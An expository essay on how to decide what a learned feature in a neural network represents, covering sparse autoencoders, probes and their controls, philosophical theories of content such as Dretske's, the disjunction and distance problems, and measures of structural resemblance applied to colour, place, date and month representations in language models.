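# What Makes a Learned Neural-Network Feature Represent Something

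## Learned features and the question of what they represent

A learned feature is a part of a trained artificial neural network (for example, a single unit or a pattern across many units) that researchers take to represent something, such as the colour red, a date or a famous bridge. Interpretability, the field that studies how networks get from their inputs to their outputs, depends heavily on claims about what features represent. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such claims true of a brain.

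The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The texts that activated it most strongly were nearly all about the bridge. Similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although the researchers had used only text to find the feature. They also reported features for security holes in code, lying and deception.

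The feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge, famous landmarks, or something for which English has no word. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name fits only the strongest activations. Which of these it represents matters little for a bridge, but the same question matters more for lying. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature that represents lying as a topic could be active while a model honestly summarises a play about a liar.

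### Layers, activations and training

A network consists of layers of units, often called neurons. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The function's output is the unit's activation. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each unit.

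The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights, run the network on some examples and compute a loss, a number that is higher the worse the outputs are. They then use calculus to find, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. They move each weight a little in that direction and repeat the process with new examples. This is called gradient descent. The basic task for a language model is next-token prediction, in which the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

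The training loss measures only a network's outputs. Nobody specifies what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, yet the middle layers often become orderly. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe the standard case of an image classifier trained on raw pixels, where early layers may come to work as edge detectors while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects.

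### Neurons, directions and latents

The single neuron is the obvious candidate for a feature, and early work on image models found neurons that seemed to respond to red or to vertical edges. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. If one neuron is active for both cat faces and car fronts, its activation alone is not enough to determine which of them is in the picture.

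Researchers therefore moved to directions in activation space. In a layer with two units, for example, an input that produces the activations (3, 4) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input that produces (4, −3) has a strength of 0 along that direction, although both units are active. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a reason to expect that features need not line up with individual neurons in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and no operation in that stream singles out the axes of individual units. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks encode many more features than a layer has units, by using directions that are nearly at right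 angles to each other. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as unproven for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

If there are more directions than units, one needs a method for finding them, and the most popular has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write x for the activations of a layer on one input. An SAE with F latents (its own internal units) approximates x by

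x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

with a learned vector eᵢ and a learned number cᵢ. Training looks for values that minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The term before the plus sign measures the approximation error, and the term after it penalizes every active latent, which pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. λ sets the size of the penalty. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the approximation explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one latent from the largest SAE, in which about 65% of the latents were never active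 in a sample of 10 million tokens.

It is thus slightly odd to call a latent a feature *of the network*. Its direction dᵢ lies in the network's activation space, but the network ordinarily runs without the SAE and need not compute fᵢ(x) anywhere. The SAE's approximation also loses information that the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. Which latents appear also depends partly on the data used for the SAE. None of this shows that the latents are artefacts, but finding a latent for X does not by itself show that the network represents X.

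Researchers still use "feature" for neurons, directions and latents, and some also use it for nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis rather than sloppiness. Sharkey and colleagues say that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

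### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" also has a worse but avoidable ambiguity. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) found that two founding papers of the field use it both for things inside the network and for things outside it. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside the network. Elhage and colleagues, writing on superposition in 2022, mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but at one point they called curve detectors a feature.

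Williams's remedy is a distinction from philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, and the *content* is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. Nobody confuses the line's width in millimetres with the river's width in metres, but people do confuse vehicle and content in neural networks, partly because the only convenient name for a vehicle is often the content that somebody has proposed for it.

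The distinction also separates two research questions. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model uses single neurons or directions to do so. A method for answering one question may not help with the other. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate vehicles, but its equations don't specify what those vehicles represent.

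Usage has not settled since. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for a pattern in the input data and "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition places features inside the network, but it also requires them to be linked to concepts, so it partly settles by definition the question of what features represent.

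From here on, "feature" means a neuron, direction or SAE latent in a trained network that may or may not represent something. We call things in the world properties and objects, not features.

### What a theory of representation has to explain

Machine learning has a loose sense of "representation" in which any state between input and output is one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word then no longer picks out anything of much theoretical use. Following the philosopher William Ramsey, he argues that calling a state a representation in this sense means only that it has some causal part in the processing. That may be fine for engineering. Landau and Keren think it is, and see a problem only when people draw conclusions about what a model represents from facts about its encodings. "This latent represents lying" is such a conclusion, so it needs the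 more demanding sense, in which a representation is an internal state with a content.

A theory of representation in that sense has to distinguish states that represent from those that merely take part in processing, and explain why a given state has the content it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats these as separate questions and adds a third, about the target, which is what a representation is aimed at on a particular occasion. If you see a crumpled sheet of paper blow down the street and take it for a cat, the vehicle is some state of your brain, its content is *cat*, and its target is the paper. Misrepresentation is this mismatch between content and target.

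Many philosophers hold that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent. If a state's content is *cat*, it is true only of cats, so applying it to a dog must be a mistake; otherwise, its content would not be just *cat*. The possibility of error also distinguishes representation from information in the sense of reliable covariation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they do not misrepresent it. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information in this sense is always true, while a representation may not be.

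In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan ties the possibility of error to a second requirement, determinate content. A state has determinate content if it represents one specific thing rather than any of several rivals that fit the same facts. Unless a theory settles the condition under which a state is accurate, we can't use the theory to determine whether the state is ever wrong. Her example is the state in a frog's brain that triggers a snap of the tongue. Theorists have proposed that it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Suppose the frog snaps at a small, dark, inedible pellet rolling past. The state misrepresents the pellet if its content is *fly*, but represents it accurately if its content is *small dark moving thing*.

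*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network whose task involves judging whether two items are the same. When the network treats two different items alike and gives the wrong output, the paper describes it as natural to say that an internal state misrepresents them as the same, and suggests that this may help explain the error. Giving this explanation requires first establishing that the state represents sameness, rather than some other property that both items happened to have.

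### An invented mushroom classifier

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose someone trains a network to sort photographs of mushrooms into "poisonous" and "edible". The training set has 1,000 photographs, half of poisonous mushrooms and half of edible ones. Each has a correct training label, which is the answer the network's output should match. One layer contains a unit, u, whose activation is 1 when the cap is red and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "poisonous" when u is 1 and "edible" when u is 0.

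| | Red cap (u = 1) | Cap of another colour (u = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Edible | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The output is right for the 450 red poisonous mushrooms and the 450 edible ones of other colours, or 90% of the 1,000. We understand how the network works, including when u is active, what follows when it is, and how often the result is correct. Real units are rarely this simple. The question is what u represents.

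The feature might represent red caps, or it might represent poisonous mushrooms, which the network detects by their redness. Or it might represent mushrooms labelled poisonous, since matching the training labels lowered the loss.

The readings differ on the 50 red edible mushrooms. If u represents red caps, its activation of 1 on these photographs is accurate because the caps are red, and u is accurate on all 1,000 photographs. If u represents poisonous mushrooms, it misrepresents all 50, because it indicates poison where there is none. It also misrepresents them if it represents mushrooms labelled poisonous, because their training labels read "edible".

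The network gives the same wrong outputs on those 50 photographs whichever reading is correct, but u itself is wrong on only one of the readings. If u represents red caps, u is correct and the mistake occurs later, in the step from "red" to "poisonous". If u represents poison, u is already wrong and the later step passes the mistake on.

Another 50 outputs are wrong, on the poisonous mushrooms whose caps are not red. The poison reading doesn't settle whether u misrepresents these mushrooms, because it doesn't specify whether an activation of 0 represents anything. If 0 represents *not poisonous*, u is wrong on 100 photographs in total. If u represents something only when it is active, these 50 cases are omissions, and the number of errors stays at 50. On the red-cap reading, u makes no mistake on these photographs in either case.

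The 1,000 photographs can't show whether u represents poison or the training label, because the label is correct in every one. If a careless annotator had labelled a red edible mushroom poisonous, u would be wrong about the poison but right about the label. The set contains no such photograph, but the label reading is still worth considering because the loss compared the network's output with the training labels, not with the mushrooms themselves.

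## What a correlation between a feature and its input shows

Researchers often name a feature after the inputs that activate it, as if it represented whatever it correlates with. Because u correlates with red caps, poison and the training label, this approach needs a measure of correlation to choose among them.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a property T is its entropy:

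H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values of T, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If R is a feature's activation, H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows R, and the mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Half of the 1,000 mushrooms have red caps, so the uncertainty about redness starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0 for anyone who knows u, because u is 1 for all the red caps and for nothing else. So u carries 1 bit about red caps. The uncertainty about poison also starts at 1 bit, but a mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 0.9 if u is 1 and 0.1 if u is 0. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is

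−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and u therefore carries about 0.53 bits about poison. It carries the same amount about the training label, which is correct in every photograph.

These numbers depend on the photographs as well as the network. If all the red mushrooms had been poisonous and all the others edible, the same unit with the same weights would have carried 1 bit about poison. The direction of the correlation doesn't affect the numbers, so a unit that was active for every cap except the red ones would also carry 1 bit about red caps.

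### Training and reading a probe

A real layer has thousands of units with continuous activations, so nobody can read the mutual information off a table. Researchers train a probe instead, a small model that predicts a property from the activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations h at one layer and fit, in the simplest case,

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

where softmax turns the results into a probability for each possible label. Only A and b change during this training, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. A probe on u alone would score 100% for red caps and 90% for poison.

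*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that H(T), the entropy of a property T, minus a probe's average loss in bits is a lower bound on I(T; R), the mutual information between T and the representation R. A probe that predicts T well therefore shows that R contains information about T, but a probe that predicts it badly may just be too weak to extract that information.

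A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't represent what the probe detects. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But suppose the activations merely preserved the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from the moves, even if the network had not represented the board.

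### Controls for the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned a part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Testing on new sentences doesn't prevent this, because most of their words also appeared in training. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

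| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gains 0.1 percentage points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may reflect its capacity to memorise. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

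Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes in their 2026 survey, and researchers have adapted the controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a language model would recover an answer if researchers copied in a hidden state from a chain of thought. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One set of control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the real probes for a parity task were clearly not just memorising, since they scored at least 99.97% while control probes stayed within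 0.2 points of the 50% baseline.

Researchers have disputed what a control task measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the probe alone accounts for performance on random labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so a probe's complexity counts against it.

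### What a layer can add to its input

Pimentel and colleagues make the more basic objection that if a probe can get the part of speech from the activations, the information was there, whether or not the probe "learned the task". They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, given that people learn words by memorising them. They think researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations contain.

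But this has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, no function c can add information about T:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A layer's activations are a function of the input, so they cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. If two species of mushroom look identical in photographs and only one is poisonous, no layer can separate them. A layer may also keep all the information in its input. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the language model BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences. If so, its activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves, and we know this before training any probe. We would therefore learn about language rather than about BERT from a perfect probe.

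They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They estimated that BERT's vectors held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the estimate for BERT was 0.06 bits lower than for fastText. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, so this result shows how far real probes are from perfect ones.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that probing should estimate usable information rather than mutual information. An encrypted document carries as much mutual information about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information ignores how much computation decryption takes. Usable information replaces H(T | R) with the lowest average loss that any function in a chosen family V can achieve when predicting T from R. If V contains every function, usable information equals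 mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a layer *can* carry more usable information than the network's input, because earlier layers have already done some of the computation needed to predict T.

This seems to explain better why people use probes, but it makes the answer depend on V. The information a linear probe can easily extract may play no part in the network's output, and the probe may be unable to extract information that later layers use.

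### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the many comparisons it involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods can produce plausible findings from networks with random weights. It cites work in which researchers used sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

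The paper proposes to run the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it. If k of those versions score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe for poison scores 90% on the mushroom classifier. If none of 100 random networks reaches 90%, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 of them do, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the score is weak evidence that training contributed to it.

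The paper applied this test to BERT, with 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The results were more favourable for probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the word vectors, before any further processing, accounted for about 45% of the variance. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than those on the random ones.

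Probes can find real information about sentiment and parts of speech in a random network, because a random layer passes on much of what is in the words, and the words predict both. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute what the probe found.

The test can't show whether the feature represents red caps or poison, because the classifier could beat every random network on both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and calls it non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and better error bars don't rule any of them out.

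### Dretske's theory of content as information

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to explain the content of thoughts. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that content derives from information. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of his definition, under suitable background conditions, a state carries the information that something is true exactly when the state's occurrence makes it certain (a probability of 1). Following the philosopher Harding, they connect such theories to probing and treat a nearly perfect probe as evidence that the activations carry information about the world.

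Dretske's condition requires certainty. When u is 1, the cap is certainly red, so u carries the information that the cap is red. But the mushroom is poisonous with a probability of only 0.9, so u does not carry the information that it is poisonous, even though the mutual information between u and poisonousness is well above zero.

A state cannot carry false information in this sense, so Dretske allowed for error by making a state's content depend on the information it carries at the end of a learning period. After that period, the state can occur when its content is false. If the developers had left the 50 red edible mushrooms out of the training set, for example, u would have been active on 450 photographs, all of poisonous mushrooms, and its activation on a red edible mushroom later could count as an error.

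But all 450 mushrooms would also have had red caps. Both contents would have had a probability of 1 during learning, and so would *red or purple cap*, which is true whenever the cap is red. The learning period allows for error but doesn't determine which content u has, or therefore whether u's response to the later mushroom is an error.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose horses usually cause some state of your brain, but a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents horses and that the cow caused a mistake, but we need a reason not to say that it represents *horse or cow on a dark night*, in which case there was no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory that always chooses the longer content makes misrepresentation impossible.

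In the original training set, 50 of u's activations are wrong if an activation represents poison, but none are wrong if it represents *red and poisonous or red and edible*. That content is equivalent to *red*, so its longer wording is no reason to reject it as contrived.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes an older reply, on which only causes under normal conditions fix content. Darkness isn't a normal condition for recognising animals, so the cow seen in the dark doesn't help fix the content. One objection is that the content could then be *horse under normal conditions* instead of *horse*. The reply fails for u even without this objection, because red edible mushrooms activate u in good light. Landau and Keren conclude more generally that, in machine learning, measurements of covariance cannot explain why a state has one content rather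 than another.

### The distance problem

The horse also causes a pattern of light on your retina, and that pattern causes the brain state. The state correlates with the pattern, with the surface that reflected the light and with the horse. The problem of determining which of these the state represents is called the distance problem, or distality problem.

For u, the chain runs from a mushroom to its red cap, to a patch of red pixels in the photograph, and then through the earlier layers to u. Suppose each of the 500 red caps produced such a patch and nothing else did. Then u carries 1 bit about the patch and 1 bit about the cap, so mutual information doesn't determine which of them u represents. If a white cap under a red lamp activated u, the activation would be correct if u represents red pixels but an error if u represents a red cap.

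The philosopher Peter Schulte replies by appealing to constancy mechanisms, which keep a response to an object stable while the sensory input changes. If a network corrected for the colour of the lamp, many different pixel patterns would produce the same activation, and they would share a cause in the colour of the cap. But they would also all belong to the set of patterns that produce that activation, so the disjunction problem returns. Schulte therefore adds a "naturalness" condition, which *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* criticises as ad hoc. Even if the reply works, it explains only how the feature could represent the cap rather than the pixels, not how it could represent the poison.

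### Choosing the strongest correlation

Perhaps a feature represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. By this rule, u represents red caps rather than poison, since it carries 1 bit about cap colour and 0.53 bits about poison. This answer has further support, because u still provides 0.47 bits about the colour if you already know whether the mushroom is poisonous, but nothing more about poison if you already know the colour.

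But u then makes no errors, even on the 50 red edible mushrooms. One could accept this and attribute the network's wrong outputs to the later step to "poisonous". In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) consider a similar case, a network that classifies faces as old by detecting wrinkles. They say that if it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles were there. They conclude that the network does not represent age. They also deny that it represents anything in their stronger sense, because it assumes nothing that could later turn out to be false.

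There are several ways to define the strongest correlation. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and distality* (2019) examined eight theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids. Some could handle the disjunction problem and others the distance problem, but none could handle both.

- Choose the content that is most probable given the state. Adding an alternative that sometimes accompanies the state always raises this probability. Given that u is 1, *poisonous* has a probability of 0.9, but *poisonous or red and edible* has a probability of 1.
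- Choose the content that makes the state most probable. This removes the automatic advantage of disjunctions, but a distant cause can never beat a nearer one through which all its influence passes. If some red caps look brown in deep shade, a red cap makes u = 1 less probable than a patch of red pixels does. In the 1,000 photographs the rule also has a tie, because *red* and *red and edible* both give u = 1 a probability of 1.

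Roche and Sober leave open the possibility that content depends partly on probability. Their result is compatible with theories that add another factor, such as the function of a state, as teleosemantics does.

In an artificial network, a feature's activation is a fixed function of the input, so some condition on the input always correlates with it perfectly, even if that condition is just being an input that activates the feature. If a feature represents whatever correlates with it most strongly, it can therefore never misrepresent anything unless someone restricts the candidates. In probing, the researcher restricts them by choosing which properties to test. Someone who tested u for poison, size and habitat might well find that poison was the strongest correlate and count 50 red edible mushrooms as misrepresented. If they added cap colour to the list, red would become the strongest correlate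 and all 50 errors would disappear, with no change to the network.

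## How structural resemblance is measured and where it has been found

The dots on a road map never change, so they don't correlate with anything, but they are arranged like the towns. Some theories of representation therefore start from the relations among many internal states rather than from what activates each one. The mushroom classifier's unit u is too simple to illustrate this, because it has only two activations, 0 and 1, and the only relation between them (one is higher) fits any property that divides mushrooms into two groups. Applying the idea requires features with more values, or whole layers.

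### Relation-preserving maps

Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R between them, and let W be a set of outside things with a relation S. A map f from V to W preserves the relation if, for any two states v₁ and v₂,

R(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when S(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

If a map assigns things to states so that two states stand in the internal relation exactly when the things assigned to them stand in the outside relation, then V structurally resembles W with respect to R and S. Many authors call this a structural correspondence.

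Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at 0, 100, 200 and 400 km, and their names produce activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 in some feature. Towns further along the road have higher activations, so the map from activations to towns preserves order exactly. It preserves distances only roughly, because B is 100 km from both A and C, but its activation differs from A's by 0.3 and from C's by 0.1. Resemblances in real networks are nearly always approximate, so researchers measure how close they are.

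The dots on a paper map are related by distance in space, just as the towns are. A neural network's activations are not arranged in space like the towns. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that structural correspondence requires only the same pattern of relations, and the relations themselves can differ. His example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the strengths of the connections follow the pattern of the distances between places.

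On these theories, resemblance is at least part of what makes one structure represent another. Few of their defenders think resemblance is enough, because it is so common. Most also require the system to exploit it.

### Three measures of resemblance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers choose a set of items, record the activations that each one evokes, and calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of items. They do the same for the outside things and then correlate the two lists. For the four towns, the lists (here of distances rather than similarities) are:

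| Pair | Distance along the road (km) | Difference in activation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 200 | 0.4 |
| A and D | 400 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 100 | 0.1 |
| B and D | 300 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 200 | 0.4 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is about 0.95. None of the other 23 ways to assign the four activations to the four towns gives a correlation this high. Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order of the numbers. It compares every row with every other row, and is 1 if the two columns always order the rows the same way and −1 if they always order them in opposite ways. Two of the 15 comparisons here involve a tie, and the columns agree on the other 13.

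Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with dot products. Write φᵢ for the activations that item i evokes in one representation and φ̄ for their average over all items, and calculate

K̄ᵢⱼ = (φᵢ − φ̄) · (φⱼ − φ̄)

for every i and j. With L̄ᵢⱼ for the same quantity in the other representation,

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. With their averages subtracted, the towns' positions are −175, −75, 25 and 225, and the activations are −0.375, −0.075, 0.025 and 0.425. This gives a CKA of about 0.98. RSA gave 0.95 on the same data, so scores can't be compared across measures.

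Neighbour overlap ignores most of this detail. For each item, researchers find the k nearest other items in each representation, count how many appear on both lists and divide by k, then average the results over all items. With k = 1, A's nearest neighbour is B, C's is B and D's is C, both on the road and in the activations. B is equally close to A and C on the road but closer to C in the activations, so the overlap is 1 if the tie is broken in favour of C and 0.75 if it is broken in favour of A. Since only the order of the distances matters, applying the same increasing function to all of them leaves the overlap unchanged, although it can lower CKA.

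### Colour words

CIELAB is a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words in a similar way. They used data from 51 people who named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common terms, they calculated the average CIELAB position of the samples given that name. They then applied RSA to the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

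When the colour terms appeared in sentences from the web, Kendall's correlation was 0.26 for BERT's best layer and 0.25 for ELECTRA's. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.26 means about 63% of the comparisons agree and 37% are reversed. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33 on colour words without a surrounding sentence. But the average over all layers in that setting was close to zero, so choosing the best layer makes the result look stronger than it is. None of the correlations was significant when the colours' positions were randomly shuffled.

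Much simpler methods also captured some of this structure. Listing how strongly each colour term is associated with every other word within three words of it gave 0.17, and fastText's fixed word vectors gave 0.23. Abdou and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining captures the structure markedly better than simple word statistics, but fastText's score on this measure is close to BERT's. The resemblance seems real but modest, and much of it is already present in word co-occurrence.

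### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. Williams describes them as having trained the language models on a tailored dataset, but they trained only probes, both linear and nonlinear, and the models had already learned whatever they had learned from ordinary text. They ran names such as "Fenway Park" through each model, recorded the activations on the last token, and fitted probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The nonlinear probes did little or no better than the linear ones. These are the linear probes' results on new names for the largest model, Llama-2-70b, where R² is the share of the variance that the probe accounts for:

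| Names | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 |

RSA compares distances without fitting anything, whereas a probe learns a map from activations to coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geometry could therefore come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has one unrelated feature for each country. A probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude and predict that every place lies at the centre of its country. Its predictions would be fairly accurate even though the model did not represent France as being near Spain.

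To test whether a model had learned the geometry, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* left out all the places in one country, trained a probe on the rest, and repeated this for other countries. The error for each place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the world dataset, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119). The paper calls this weak evidence that the model learned the geometry, since the model could also have features for regions larger than countries. The paper also reports single neurons whose activation follows place or time. One in the smallest Llama-2 model has a correlation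 of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody had trained that neuron to predict dates, so the probe can't have supplied this ordering.

A straight direction may be too simple a description of what these models learned. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to the same data, using 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, but fits curves and curved surfaces in Llama 2-7b instead of straight directions. Similar years can then lie close together on a curve that bends through many dimensions of the activation space.

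### Geometry from the statistics of text

Models trained to predict text can arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and February occur together about as often as May and June do. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry in word-embedding models, which assign a vector to each word, and their predictions also match the geometry in large language models.

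For the months, one can illustrate the argument with a 12 × 12 table of how much more or less often two months occur together than they would if all pairs of months were equally likely. Because of the symmetry, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Sines and cosines are the natural building blocks (the eigenvectors) of any such table. If nearby months occur together more often, the strongest building blocks are typically the two waves that take a full year to repeat. A model that compresses the table into two dimensions will keep these, and it will then put month m at a point proportional to

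(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

These 12 points form a circle. If its radius is 1, January is about 0.52 from February and 2 from July. According to Karkada and colleagues, the same kind of symmetry explains why historical years form a smooth curve and why a linear probe can find the coordinates of cities. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to many other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere, and uses it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had recently found in large language models.

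The models may still represent more than word statistics. Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the geometry persisted. They prove that this robustness is expected if an underlying variable controls which words occur together. The time of year could be such a variable, since it affects how often each month occurs near "snow" or "harvest". In that case, the text has this structure because the calendar has it. The model's states then resemble both the calendar and the pattern of words, and a high RSA or CKA score doesn't determine which of them the states represent.

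### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

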